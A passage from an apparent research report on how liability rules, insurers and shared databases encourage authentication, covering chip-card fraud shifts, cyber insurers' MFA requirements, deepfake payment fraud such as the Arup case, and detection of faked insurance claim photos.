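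The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa reported 47% less counterfeit fraud in May 2016 than a year earlier (ABA Banking Journal, 2016) and an 80% reduction by the end of 2018 (*Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent*, 2019). Both figures cover only shops that had switched to chips. Criminals can use counterfeit cards at shops that have not switched, so the figures overstate the effect on the country as a whole. Mastercard reported a 54% drop in the first year (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015*, 2016).

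The national decline was smaller. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, surveyed the card networks for the central bank and found that in-person card fraud fell by about a fifth, from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Chips authenticated only 26.4% of in-person spending in 2016, up from 3.2% in 2015.

Counterfeit fraud on debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021, the Kansas City Fed found. On the smaller debit networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, it fell from $3.20 per $10,000 in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021. In Australia and France it was around $0.10. The American figures come from debit cards issued by large banks, and nobody has published comparable national rates for credit cards since 2016.

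The stripe may explain part of the rebound. Criminals fit hidden readers to fuel pumps and cash machines, copy the stripes, and put the data on new cards with deliberately broken chips. When a chip terminal cannot read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe and accept the payment.

American networks also let most people pay without a PIN, so a chip did little to stop a thief with a stolen card. Losses from lost or stolen debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks almost tripled as a share of in-person spending, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021. Countries that required a PIN had much lower rates.

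### What the shift cost shops

Hayashi and colleagues compared a year of payments before the shift with the first year after it. For in-person payments without a PIN, the share of sales that shops lost to fraud rose sixfold. Shops lost over $900 per $1 million of these sales when the card was swiped and about $2 when the chip was read. Total fraud on stripe payments had not increased, so the researchers attributed the rise mainly to the shift. However, they found more chargebacks at fuel stations, which were still exempt, and suggested that criminals were stepping up stripe fraud while they still could.

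Some shops paid for fraud even though they had tried to comply. A new terminal could not process chips until it was certified, and smaller shops waited longer for certification. Visa responded in 2016 by stopping chargebacks on counterfeit purchases under $25 and by limiting how many fraudulent purchases on one account a bank could charge back.

A Florida grocer, B&R Supermarket, sued the four networks in March 2016. It alleged that they had conspired to move billions of dollars of losses onto shops by adopting nearly identical rules on the same day. The networks replied that a common timetable made the change less confusing. According to another Kansas City Fed briefing, separate standards and dates would have confused both shops and customers, and constant lawsuits could discourage networks from cooperating on security.

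The networks eventually settled for $231.7 million while denying wrongdoing (American Banker, *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M*). The court had already concluded that the shops had no direct evidence of collusion (Nilson Report, *Merchants Settle with Visa and Mastercard*). A judge gave the settlement final approval in April 2026, according to the shops' lawyers (Robbins LLP, *Credit Card Chip Settlement*). The rule is still in force.

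### Fraud in online purchases

A chip does not protect a purchase on a website, where the buyer types in a card number. Sullivan reported that British losses to internet, phone and mail-order fraud rose 92.6% between 2004 and 2007, while the country was converting to chip cards. Losses from lost and stolen cards and from identity theft halved over the same years, but total card fraud still rose 6%.

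In the United States, fraud in remote payments also rose, from $3.40 billion in 2015 to $4.57 billion in 2016, which Gerdes and colleagues found more than offset the fall in shops. But people were also buying more online. Another Kansas City Fed briefing found no surge in the online fraud rate for debit cards, which allows for this growth. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, the rate rose by 2.6 basis points in the two years before the liability shift and by less than 2 in the two years after it. The briefing suggests that criminals had less reason to move online because counterfeiting in shops remained possible, and that American websites already had better defences than European ones had in the early 2000s.

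Shops usually bear the loss when online purchases are fraudulent. Largely for this reason, their share of all debit card fraud losses on large banks' cards rose from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. Over the same period, the banks' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%, and cardholders' share rose from under 2% to 21.8%. The liability shift explains only part of these changes.

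The card networks also offered shops a liability shift for online sales. If a shop uses 3-D Secure, a system in which the bank checks the buyer's identity with a password or code, the bank takes on the loss from fraud. Only about 3% of American merchants used that kind of check in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service, and use remained narrower than in Europe. The extra step may put buyers off, and a shop can lose more from abandoned purchases than from fraud. This is less of a problem at a shop counter, where a customer already holding a card and groceries is unlikely to leave over a slow terminal.

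### Applying the game to photos

The bank that bore the counterfeit loss on a card also issued the card, so it could give its customers chips. An insurer cannot do that with phones. The phone maker would have to pay for signing, and it gains only if signing helps it sell phones or improves its reputation. In the game's notation, its *d* may be smaller than its *c*. If so, the only stable outcome is that it does not sign, and telling everyone to move on the same day would not help.

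Managed capture avoids the problem because the insurer both supplies the signing app and checks the result. Like Target, the insurer can upgrade both sides itself.

A liability rule for open signing would have to put the loss on a party that can prevent it. Drivers are poor candidates, because honest drivers have no fakes to stop, so liability gives them no reason to buy a signing phone, and dishonest ones are already committing fraud. The card rule worked on shops because a shop is usually an honest party between the criminal and the bank. Repair shops and car-hire firms are in a similar position, so a liability clause in their contracts with the insurer has a better chance of working.

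No organisation has contracts with both phone makers and insurers, as Visa has with shops and banks. Insurers could try to set a common date among themselves, but the four card networks spent ten years in court over theirs. A government could write the rule instead, as governments helped do for chip cards in Europe. For cheques deposited by photo, banks already have something closer to the card rule, since federal regulations allocate some of those losses between banks.

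Even a good liability rule would work only if victims noticed the fraud. A cardholder who sees a false purchase on her statement can start a chargeback, but an insurer may never learn that a photo was fake. As long as the insurer accepts unsigned photos from customers with older phones, a forger can also send an unsigned photo, just as card forgers broke the chip to make the terminal fall back to the magnetic stripe.

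### How web encryption spread without a liability shift

Website owners had a similar choice about encryption, which stops people on the network from reading or altering a page on its way to a visitor. The original protocol, SSL, appeared in 1995. Encrypted pages took 21 years to reach 40% of web traffic, then grew to nearly all of it within the next eight, according to the blog post *Navigating Content Authentication In the Age of Generative AI*, which gives no source for these figures.

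A website needs the same type of certificate as a signing camera to encrypt its pages, but issued for a web address. For years, site owners usually bought certificates and installed and renewed them by hand. In 2016 Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, began issuing them in large numbers through ACME, a protocol that lets a web server request and renew its own certificate. The blog post credits this change and growing public alarm about data breaches and government surveillance. Browser makers also pressured sites to encrypt by marking unencrypted ones as not secure.

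Let's Encrypt reduced the cost *c* in the game almost to zero, so even a small benefit was enough to justify encrypting a site, and no insurer or bank had to shift losses. The standoff was also weaker than the one over chip cards because browsers could already read encrypted pages, so site owners never had to wait for visitors to upgrade.

The same post describes other kinds of signing that stayed rare while they were awkward to use. The European Union's 1999 law on digital signatures strongly favoured cryptographic ones, but few people used them, partly because the tools were difficult. Software makers have been able to sign their programs since at least 1995, but cost and complexity limited this too. In the United States, cryptographic signing of documents grew quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when most states passed laws that let notaries work online and required cryptographic signing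 when they did.

Phone makers could do for photos what Let's Encrypt did for websites by adding signing in a software update and turning it on by default, at no cost to the driver. Browser-style warnings would be harder to introduce for unsigned photos, because a site owner can get a free certificate the same day, while a driver whose phone cannot sign would have to buy another phone.

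## Cyber insurers, multi-factor authentication and cover for deepfake fraud

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two kinds of proof to log in, such as a password and a code from an app on the user's phone, so a criminal who has stolen only the password cannot get in. Since about 2021, insurers have required most companies to use MFA before covering them against ransomware. This is the nearest modern parallel to an insurer demanding signed photos, because the safeguard is digital and insurers imposed it without relying on a card network's rules.

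Insurers had one advantage with MFA that they would lack with photo authentication. A company that turns on MFA is safer the same day, whatever other companies do. A signed photo does little until somebody checks it, just as chip cards did little until shops had terminals.

### From a discount to a condition of cover

In 1997 the American insurer AIG began selling one of the first cyber insurance policies, which paid up to $250,000 in legal costs and settlements after a breach of credit card data. It cost $2,500 a year, or $1,875 if the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified the customer's website. Mauro and Grossman (2025) recount this history in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, which the cyber insurer Coalition funded. They also quote the security expert Bruce Schneier, who predicted in 2001 that a company's premium would soon depend on its brand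 of firewall, much as a mill's fire premium depended on its sprinklers.

Competition prevented this for two decades. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the history of cyber insurance into phases of experimentation, data breaches and ransomware. Early insurers examined each customer's security closely, but new insurers dropped the examinations to win business. Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* describes applicants and brokers seeking out the underwriters with the lowest standards and prices. One underwriter recalled that a company could answer no to every security question on the form and still get a policy.

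That recollection comes from *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study for RUSI, a British defence think tank, based on interviews and workshops. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and it can shut a business for weeks. The study also reports that the broker Aon recorded a 323% increase in ransomware claims among its clients between early 2019 and the end of 2021, and that many of the largest American cyber insurers lost money on cyber cover in 2020 and 2021.

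Insurers responded by raising premiums, cutting cover and asking far more detailed questions. To get ransomware cover, nearly everyone except very small businesses had to have MFA and off-site backups. Some insurers issued the policy but gave the customer 30 or 60 days to install MFA. Others turned applicants away, and some of those applicants came back two or three months later with the safeguards in place.

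Insurers probably had to make multi-factor authentication a condition of cover because a discount would have been too small to get companies to adopt it. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) points out that a $10,000 premium saving is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security. AIG's discount in 1997 was worth $625 a year. Atkinson had similarly made sprinklers compulsory for the mills he insured.

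Brokers' commissions also encouraged better security, at least while cover was scarce. A cyber broker earned nothing if a client could not get a policy, so brokers began checking clients' security before approaching insurers, and some helped clients install MFA. Fire insurance agents, by contrast, earned less when a safer building lowered the premium. When cyber cover is plentiful, commissions instead give brokers a reason to find a less demanding insurer.

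### Did the requirement make MFA more common?

Most of the evidence comes from people who sell insurance or security software. All ten underwriters and all five brokers whom MacColl and colleagues interviewed said insurers now based their choice of customers much more on security. An insurance executive said refusals of cover had driven much broader adoption of multi-factor authentication (MFA). These interviews took place mainly in late 2021, soon after the change, and the researchers did not count how many companies used MFA before and after.

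Pain and Romanosky, writing for an association of insurance companies, collected several surveys. In one by the security company Delinea, about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved their cover. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, another security company, 76% had increased their security spending in order to apply for cover. Neither figure is specific to MFA or shows what the companies would have bought anyway, since ransomware gave them a reason to improve their security even without an insurer.

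A study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St Gallen, which Pain and Romanosky summarise, is better evidence of what insurers paid attention to. Ning used a large broker's records of American companies from 2019 to 2022, together with security scores that outside firms computed by scanning the companies' systems. Surveys from 2021 and 2022, in which companies assessed their own security, also let Ning separate the companies that intended to apply for insurance from those that got it.

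The companies' assessments of their own security predicted which of them got cover, but their size and outside security scores did not. A company that wanted insurance therefore had good reason to make sure it could report strong security. The outside scores also had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers limited their losses mainly by capping how much cover they sold. Ning found no sign that companies became more careless after buying insurance.

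The requirement also affects only businesses that buy cyber insurance. Mauro and Grossman quote an estimate that 80% of large corporations have it but only 10% of small and medium-sized businesses do.

### Travelers sues over a false answer

In April 2022 the insurer Travelers issued a cyber policy to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois. The limit was $1 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). The company's chief executive had signed the application (Carrier Management, 2022), and Travelers understood from it that the company used multi-factor authentication.

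Ransomware hit the company in May, apparently for the second time in two years. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Travelers then found that MFA protected only the firewall, not the server or other systems. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which would cancel it as though it had never existed. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported Travelers' argument that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth.

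The two sides settled within two months. On 26 August they jointly asked the court to declare the policy void "from its inception", with no cover for any past or future claim, according to Insurance Journal. This left the company without cover for the May attack. Because the company agreed to these terms, the court did not rule on how wrong an answer must be before an insurer can void a policy.

The insurer Chubb has a milder version of the same idea. Under one of its policy extensions, a customer who leaves a known software flaw unrepaired past a deadline bears more of any resulting loss. This resembles the card networks' liability shift but works through a single contract. Several insurers told MacColl and colleagues that they would rather keep their clients than enforce conditions of this kind.

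### What insurers can learn from a questionnaire

The Travelers dispute arose partly because "Do you use MFA?" is hard to answer with a yes or no. A company may use it for staff working from home but not for its servers, or for most accounts but not for administrators' accounts. Insurers generally cannot inspect a customer's network.

Insurers can scan customers' systems from the outside, which works well for flaws visible from there. One underwriter told MacColl and colleagues that a scan in 2021 found 750 customers with a dangerous flaw in their Microsoft email servers. After phone calls and emails, five or six still had it a couple of weeks later.

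False or partial answers also make it harder to measure how much MFA reduces attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of companies without full MFA suffer a serious attack each year, and 1% of companies with it. An insurer has 1,000 customers who all said they use MFA, but 300 of them protect only part of their systems. It receives 7 claims from the 700 fully protected customers and 12 from the other 300, an overall rate of 1.9%. In this example, full MFA cuts attacks by three quarters, but in the insurer's records it appears to cut them by about half.

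Real insurers have had trouble finding even that much. An executive at a specialist insurer told the RUSI researchers that its data did not "categorically show that MFA makes that big a difference". An industry insider who had overhauled ransomware underwriting after the losses of 2020 said the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data". That quotation is from a 2023 study by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, and is repeated in slides published by NAIC (2024), the association of American insurance regulators. The study also found that lawyers routinely limit what investigators pass on after an attack, because it might help someone sue the victim. As a result, insurers often don't learn how the criminals got in.

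Evidence from outside the insurers' own files is stronger. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity, including some whose passwords had leaked. Accounts with MFA were significantly more secure, and authenticator apps worked better than codes sent by text message. Woods, who now works for Coalition, has examined insurance claims and forensic reports. According to a summary of his work by the security vendor Team Cymru, *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, stolen passwords and a lack of enforced MFA caused around 40% to 60% of incidents. Most of the rest began with software the victim had not updated, which MFA does not fix.

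Insurers probably chose a good safeguard before they had good data on it. They could do so because ransomware losses were obvious, whereas losses to fake photos can go unnoticed.

Cyber insurance prices have fallen since the ransomware crisis, and cheap cover has led insurers to drop their demands before. A company that already has multi-factor authentication is unlikely to remove it just because its insurer stops requiring it. A demand for signed photos would be easier to reverse, because customers would have to comply again with each claim.

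### When an employee sends the money

MFA stops a criminal from logging in as a company's finance chief, but it does not stop an impostor from phoning an employee and tricking them into making a payment. Insurers call this kind of deception social engineering fraud, and criminals now commit it with deepfakes, which are AI imitations of a real person's face or voice.

Companies often discover that their insurance is poorly suited to this loss. A crime policy typically pays when someone steals the company's money, for example by embezzling it or sending false orders to its bank, and a cyber policy when someone breaks into its computers. If an employee with authority to pay makes the transfer willingly, an insurer can argue that neither has happened. The lawyer Pamela Signorello has noted that traditional cyber insurance is designed for technical failures and security events, not impersonation.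 The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) advises companies to check both kinds of policy because the wording changes every year.

Insurers fill the gap by adding an endorsement to the standard policy that covers social engineering fraud. The endorsement usually has its own limit, far below the policy's main one. Law360's *AI Executive Scam Case Highlights Cyber Coverage Limits* describes an indictment over deepfakes of executives, with alleged frauds of at least $129 million, and notes that cover for such schemes is limited.

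Many of these endorsements also require a call-back. Before paying, the employee must confirm the request by phoning a number the company already had on file, not one that came with the request. If nobody made the call, the insurer may refuse the claim. According to a specialist at the insurance broker HUB, claims can depend on who transferred the money, where it went and what verification procedures the company had (Snape, 2026, *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage*).

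### Deepfake endorsements and AI exclusions

Insurers have recently begun to sell cover that mentions deepfakes by name, but it often pays for something other than stolen money. In December 2025, Coalition added a deepfake endorsement to its policies in eight countries (Coalition, 2025). The endorsement pays for a forensic report on the suspected fake, legal work to get it taken offline and help from a public relations firm. Coalition's examples are a fake video of a chief executive making inflammatory remarks and one of an employee disparaging the company's products. The listed services do not include repaying money sent to a fraudster, though other parts of a policy might cover this.

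Chubb has added deepfakes to its social engineering fraud endorsement, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Deepfakes put insurers in deep water*. The article also notes that there is no set rule about which type of policy should cover deepfakes. In July 2026, BOXX Insurance added explicit AI and deepfake cover to its cyber policy for businesses. Recamara (2026), in *BOXX Insurance adds affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to Cyberboxx Business policy*, presents this as part of a wider split in the cyber insurance market.

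Other insurers have moved to exclude AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to general liability insurance, which covers harm to other people, so they do not directly affect a company that has paid a fraudster.

If a crime policy broadly excluded deepfake fraud, the insurer would pay when a human mimic fooled an employee on the phone but not when software did. The two sides would then need error-prone forensic detection to settle a dispute over whether the voice was synthetic, and nobody may have recorded the call.

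### The Arup video call as an insurance loss

In January 2024 Arup, a British engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees, reported a fraud to Hong Kong police. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office had received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he suspected phishing, but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

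They were deepfakes, and he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. Police said they had not encountered a fake video conference in such a scheme before, the South China Morning Post reported.

Arup's insurance terms do not appear to be public. The table shows what some common types of cover might have paid, assuming a limit of $250,000 for social engineering fraud and ignoring any excess Arup would have had to pay.

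| Cover | Likely payment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber policy with no endorsement | Nothing | Nobody broke into Arup's systems |
| Crime policy with no endorsement | Nothing, or a dispute | The employee made the transfers himself |
| Social engineering endorsement | $250,000 | The loss far exceeds the limit |
| Same endorsement with a call-back condition | Nothing | The employee apparently checked with headquarters only after paying |
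| Deepfake response endorsement | Forensic and publicity costs | It does not cover the stolen money |

The first row relies on Arup's statement to CNN, reprinted in WebJosh's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*, that the fraud had not compromised any of its internal systems. The third row assumes that the insurer would treat the whole scheme as one loss, in which case it would pay about 1% of the total. Even if the insurer counted each of the 15 transfers separately, it would pay at most $3.75 million, or about 15%. On these terms Arup would bear nearly all of the loss, and its insurer would have little at stake.

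MFA would not have stopped this fraud, because the criminals did not need to log in to anything. Calling the finance chief's known number before the first transfer very probably would have. The employee relied on a video call as a check, but the criminals had arranged it. A call-back works because the employee chooses the channel. Requiring a second person to approve large payments would also have helped, provided that person checked separately instead of just joining the same call.

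Capture-time authentication would have been much harder for Arup to use than a phone call. The employee needed to know who was speaking, so every senior manager's computer would have needed signed live video with C2PA's optional identity extension, or something like it. Signing is least secure on computers. A phone call needs no new equipment and works equally well against a forged email.

### Why insurers ask for a phone call

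Forged emails are still more common than deepfake calls. Hinton (2026), in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call*, reports a Gartner survey of 297 senior security leaders, conducted between March and May 2026. In the previous year, 41% had seen at least one incident involving a deepfake on an audio call and 36% on a video call, but 79% had seen an email attack. These figures include failed attempts. Sophos confirmed only one deepfake incident among the 661 cases it handled in 2025, and the victim contained it quickly. An insurer would therefore get more from a safeguard that works against every kind of impersonation than from one aimed at synthetic video.

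Insurers have also told their shareholders and regulators little about the risk. Researchers searched 76 annual reports and other filings from 49 insurers and reinsurers, and found that only six companies mentioned deepfakes. All six treated them as a cybersecurity risk, and none connected them to the evidence in insurance claims. A company that sells voice-based risk assessment commissioned the study, which Hinton describes in *Insurers Filed Deepfakes Under Cybersecurity. The Risk Walked Into The Claims File* (2026).

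Insurers are known to make cover for deepfake and payment fraud conditional on procedures such as calling back, but not on signed media. Policy wordings are often private, so an insurer may have asked for signed media without announcing it. Mike Nelson of DigiCert, which sells digital certificates and would profit from such a demand, told Hinton's publication that it would probably be "risk-based, not universal". He thought provenance would be most useful for investigating an attack afterwards, such as finding out who started a payment and what messages the company received. The records that answer those questions are mostly emails, call recordings and system logs, so even an insurer that followed his advice would have little reason to ask for a camera that signs photos.

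## Insurance claims: capture apps, forensic scans and shared image databases

Cyber and crime insurers can leave most of the loss from a deepfake with their customer by capping the cover. A car or home insurer that pays for damage shown in a faked photo bears the loss itself, so it has a direct reason to care whether photos are real. The strength of that reason depends on how many claim photos are fake, and nobody has a good figure.

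### What insurers know about faked claims

Verisk, an American data company, surveyed 1,000 American consumers and 300 insurance claims professionals at manager level or above between December 2025 and January 2026. Its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) reports that 36% of the consumers were at least somewhat likely to make a small edit that strengthened a claim, even if it broke the insurer's rules. The share was 55% among Generation Z and 12% among baby boomers.

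The 36% comes from a question about a hypothetical claim, so it is not a fraud rate, and "a small edit" can mean many things. When Verisk asked which changes were acceptable, 52% accepted adjusting the brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see. Only 15% accepted exaggerating the damage, 13% accepted creating a photo of damage that never happened, and 13% accepted removing a photo's metadata, the record of time, place and device that a camera stores in the file. The last two got equal support even though inventing damage is a crime and messaging services often strip metadata automatically, so some respondents may not have read the list closely.

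The professionals' answers are just as hard to use. Almost all (98%) agreed that AI editing tools were driving a rise in digital media fraud, and 99% had come across manipulated documents. The second figure doesn't measure how often they see such documents, because an insurer that saw one all year would give the same answer as an insurer that saw a hundred a day. Two thirds believed such fraud often or very often went undetected, but they were guessing about cases they had not seen. Verisk also sells fraud detection software and uses these figures to advertise it.

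Insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to Association of British Insurers (ABI) figures reported in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. There were 2.7% fewer cases than in 2024, but their value rose by 14%, to an average of £14,300. Motor insurance accounted for 51,900 of the cases. The most common type of fraud was exaggerating a real loss, with 26,900 cases. Staged or invented incidents rose by 30% to about 5,600.

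None of these categories shows how often a fake photo was involved. Aviva (2026), a large British insurer, reported a growing number of claims with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but gave no number. Signed photos would not expose every fraud. In one of Aviva's examples, fraudsters deliberately caused a collision and claimed £470,000 for injuries and car hire. The crash was real, so any photos of the damage would have been genuine. The claim failed because video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene.

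### Why counts of detected fraud are weak evidence

Insurers detect more fraud when they look harder, so a rise in detected fraud doesn't necessarily mean that customers have become less honest. Ecclesiastical, a specialist British insurer, raised its detection rate from 8.3% to 13.8% in a year and credited training and staff development, according to Insurance Times' *Claims director says insurer is 'committed to tackling fraud'*.

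Insurers also count fraud differently. In *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud*, Recamara (2026) reported that Allianz UK identified more than 34,200 suspected cases in 2025 and prevented almost £174 million in losses, or about £5,100 a case. Aviva's 18,400 suspect claims were worth £233 million, or about £12,700 each. In *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*, Simms (2026) reported that Zurich found £109.3 million of fraud across 4,359 claims in twelve months, or about £25,000 each. Differences in the companies' customers may explain part of the gap in these averages, but Allianz's figures also seem to include fraud in buying policies. Aviva called its total a record, but that total was the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025.

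The national totals change after publication, so a difference of 2% or 3% between years means very little. ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion* put the 2024 total at 98,400 cases worth £1.16 billion, but the comparison in the following year's release implies about 96,500 cases worth £1.18 billion. For 2023, Which?'s *Insurance fraud tops £1bn* gave the ABI's count as 84,400, and the ABI later used 88,100.

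Australian insurers detected about A$300 million of fraud in 2025, according to Wood's *Sword of Damocles falls*. They found fraud in roughly 1% of claims, compared with about 5% in the United Kingdom. Wood infers from the gap that Australian insurers miss a lot of fraud, though some of the gap could reflect a real difference in fraud rates. Insurance Business' *AI fraud arms race forces insurers and brokers on to the front foot* cites Insurance Council of Australia figures of A$560 million in detected fraud in 2023 and about A$400 million a year in undetected fraud. Detected fraud probably did not fall by almost half while insurers were working together more closely, so the two totals must cover different claims.

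Estimates of what insurers miss are weaker still. Verisk's *Unmasking fraud* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that British insurers miss about as much fraud as they detect. In *Visual risk is growing*, Truepic, an American company that sells managed capture, uses an estimate of $308 billion a year for the United States. That figure covers every kind of insurance, not only claims that depend on photos.

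Insurers use past claims to help estimate how much to set aside for future ones. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a note by an American law firm, warns that undetected exaggeration would make those estimates less accurate.

### Scanning the photos that claimants send

Insurers have mostly turned to forensic detection, which works on the photos customers already send. In Verisk's survey, 65% used automated tools from an outside supplier, 58% used general consumer tools for spotting AI images, and 44% relied on manual review.

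Verisk's Digital Media Forensics software runs several checks on every file that comes with a claim. *The Democratization of Fraud* (Verisk, 2026) describes how the software compares a photo's metadata with the claim. If a customer reports storm damage from yesterday, but the metadata shows that the photo was taken six months ago in another state, the software alerts the adjuster. It also searches the web for the same picture, looks for edited pixels such as a dent copied from another car, and checks invoices and receipts for tampering.

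Anyone can change ordinary metadata with free software, so the date check mainly catches careless people. A capture-time signature covers the same information and would show if someone had altered it.

Competitors cannot easily copy Verisk's comparison of photos across insurers. Verisk holds more than 660 million claim images, and five of the ten largest American insurers contribute to the collection. Its software compares each new photo with all of them. Matching on this scale needs something like fingerprints, because people usually crop or compress a photo before reusing it.

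Verisk's *The rising challenge of digital media fraud* gives examples of what a shared image database can find. In one month, photos of the same damaged Segway, taken from a Reddit post, turned up in claims to six insurers. Identical photos of home dialysis equipment, supposedly damaged in a fire, were used in claims in several states. In other cases the same damage photos appeared in many claims that all involved one service provider, so the customers may not have been the ones cheating. No single insurer could have found these patterns in its own files. But Verisk picked the examples and does not give the number of matches or the share that proved to be fraud.

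Matching only finds reused pictures. Someone can generate a new picture of a dented door for every insurer, and no database will contain it. It is unclear whether Verisk's product can detect generated images yet. Verisk's article on the rising challenge lists deepfake detection among the product's tools, but its July 2026 brochure describes the feature as "coming soon". In Verisk's survey, 58% of insurers were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos, but only 32% were very confident that they could detect deepfakes. Asked about the main difficulties, 38% said their tools missed too many fakes and 35% said they raised too many false alarms.

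Many criminals still reuse photos. Andrew Gill, who leads the Insurance Council of Australia's anti-fraud work, told a conference in Sydney that the country's organised criminals were "very organised but not particularly sophisticated". They submit the same vehicles, damage photos and injury claims to one insurer after another, assuming that the companies do not share information.

### How Australian insurers began to act together

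For a long time, an insurer that spotted a false claim would refuse to pay, but the claimant could try a competitor the next day. Police showed little interest in single cases. Some insurers also believed that Australia's Privacy Act prevented them from sharing information. Gill, whom Wood quotes, replies that the Act "just provides the framework through which we can".

In November 2025 the Council announced a national platform for detecting and investigating fraud, which it would build with the technology companies Shift Technology and EXL. *ICA to build national insurance fraud detection platform* (San Jose, 2025) reported that work would begin with motor claims in early 2026. Wood describes a data analytics product that was spreading from motor to pet, travel and home contents insurance. The Council's cross-industry work uncovered about A$50 million of the A$300 million in detected fraud.

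Pooled evidence has also changed how the police respond. Insurers combined their records on one claimant who had reported 41 lightning strikes on the same house, and the police took up the case. Gill, a former police officer, had earlier led an operation that put 21 people in prison, including lawyers, doctors and physiotherapists, and removed A$400 million of fraudulent injury claims from the system. He thinks the risk of prison was the missing deterrent, since before then a fraudster usually lost only the payout.

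These accounts of success come from the insurers themselves, and Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reported in October that insurers thought their defences had not kept pace. British investigators also have a shared platform, which Verisk's *Connecting the dots* credits with saving one insurer £500,000 in a single case. In the United States, only 27% of the professionals in Verisk's survey called the industry's sharing of suspicious media strong and highly effective.

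Fire insurers pooled their loss records for much the same reason. Insurers can agree more easily to share photos than to refuse unsigned ones, because sharing doesn't require any of them to turn a customer away. Sharing also works with every phone already in use, so an insurer that joins a database has a little less need for phones that sign photos.

### One claim through a capture app

With managed capture, the customer doesn't choose what to send. Products differ, but a Truepic-style session for the driver with the dented door would go roughly like this.

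1. She reports the accident. The insurer's system opens a claim, creates a link that works only for that claim, and sends it to her phone by text message.
2. The link opens either an app, which she may have to install, or a page in her web browser. It asks for permission to use the camera and her location.
3. The app or page opens the camera itself and offers no way to choose a picture from her photo gallery. This keeps out any image she downloaded, edited or generated earlier, unless she finds a way to put it in front of the lens or feed it to the software.
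4. It asks for particular shots, such as the whole car with its number plate, the mileage, the door from a few steps back, and the dent from two angles. The insurer can vary the list, so that nobody can prepare fakes for it in advance.
5. Software records the location and takes the time from a server, because she could change the clock on her phone. An app can also look for signs of tampering, such as a program that reports a false location, and check whether the camera is pointing at a screen.
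6. The app signs each photo on the phone, together with the time, place and claim number. In a browser session, the company's server usually has to do the signing when the photo arrives.
7. The insurer's claims system receives the signed files. An adjuster sees the photos next to a map and any warnings, and estimates the repair.

The difference in the sixth step affects how much the signature proves. An app's signature can cover the photo from the moment the phone took it, while a server's covers only what happened after the upload. A web page also has limited means of checking whether its pictures come from a real camera, and some programs present a prepared video to the browser as though it were live. Insurers still have a good reason to offer the browser version, since customers may give up if they have to install an app for one claim.

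The signed file can be in C2PA's format, so that other people could check it too, though usually only the insurer needs to. Truepic names insurance, vehicle warranties and business credentialing among the industries that adopted capture tools early. Debevoise also suggests a version that needs no special software, in which an adjuster watches over a live video call and tells the claimant where to point the camera. That takes an employee's time, but it's hard to fake a car on video while following live instructions.

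### Photos that the claimant's phone has already signed

With open signing, the driver could photograph the door at the roadside, before calling the insurer, and send the file later with its Content Credentials intact. The insurer would have to set up its systems to keep them, because many upload pages shrink a photo or convert it to another format, which breaks the match between the photo and its hash. Debevoise suggests asking claimants for native files, meaning the originals, to make forensic checks easier. Submitting the originals would also preserve any signature.

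Verisk, one of the industry's main suppliers, is a contributing member of C2PA. Of the insurers it surveyed, 54% had increased staff training over the previous year, 51% had written new guidance for adjusters, 47% had bought or built detection technology and 33% had joined or expanded data-sharing schemes. But neither Verisk's list of actions nor Debevoise's list of techniques includes accepting or rewarding Content Credentials.

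An insurer could be checking photos for signatures without announcing it, since software that examines metadata can verify them at the same time. That would help the insurer a little, but it would not make signing more common, because a faster settlement or a lower premium for signed photos can influence customers only if they know about it.

When asked about the next three to five years, 45% of the professionals in the survey expected stricter documentation or proof of loss from claimants, and 48% expected more regulation or consistency in how the industry documents media. Either change could involve signed photos, though guided capture would satisfy the insurers just as well.

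### What each remedy would save

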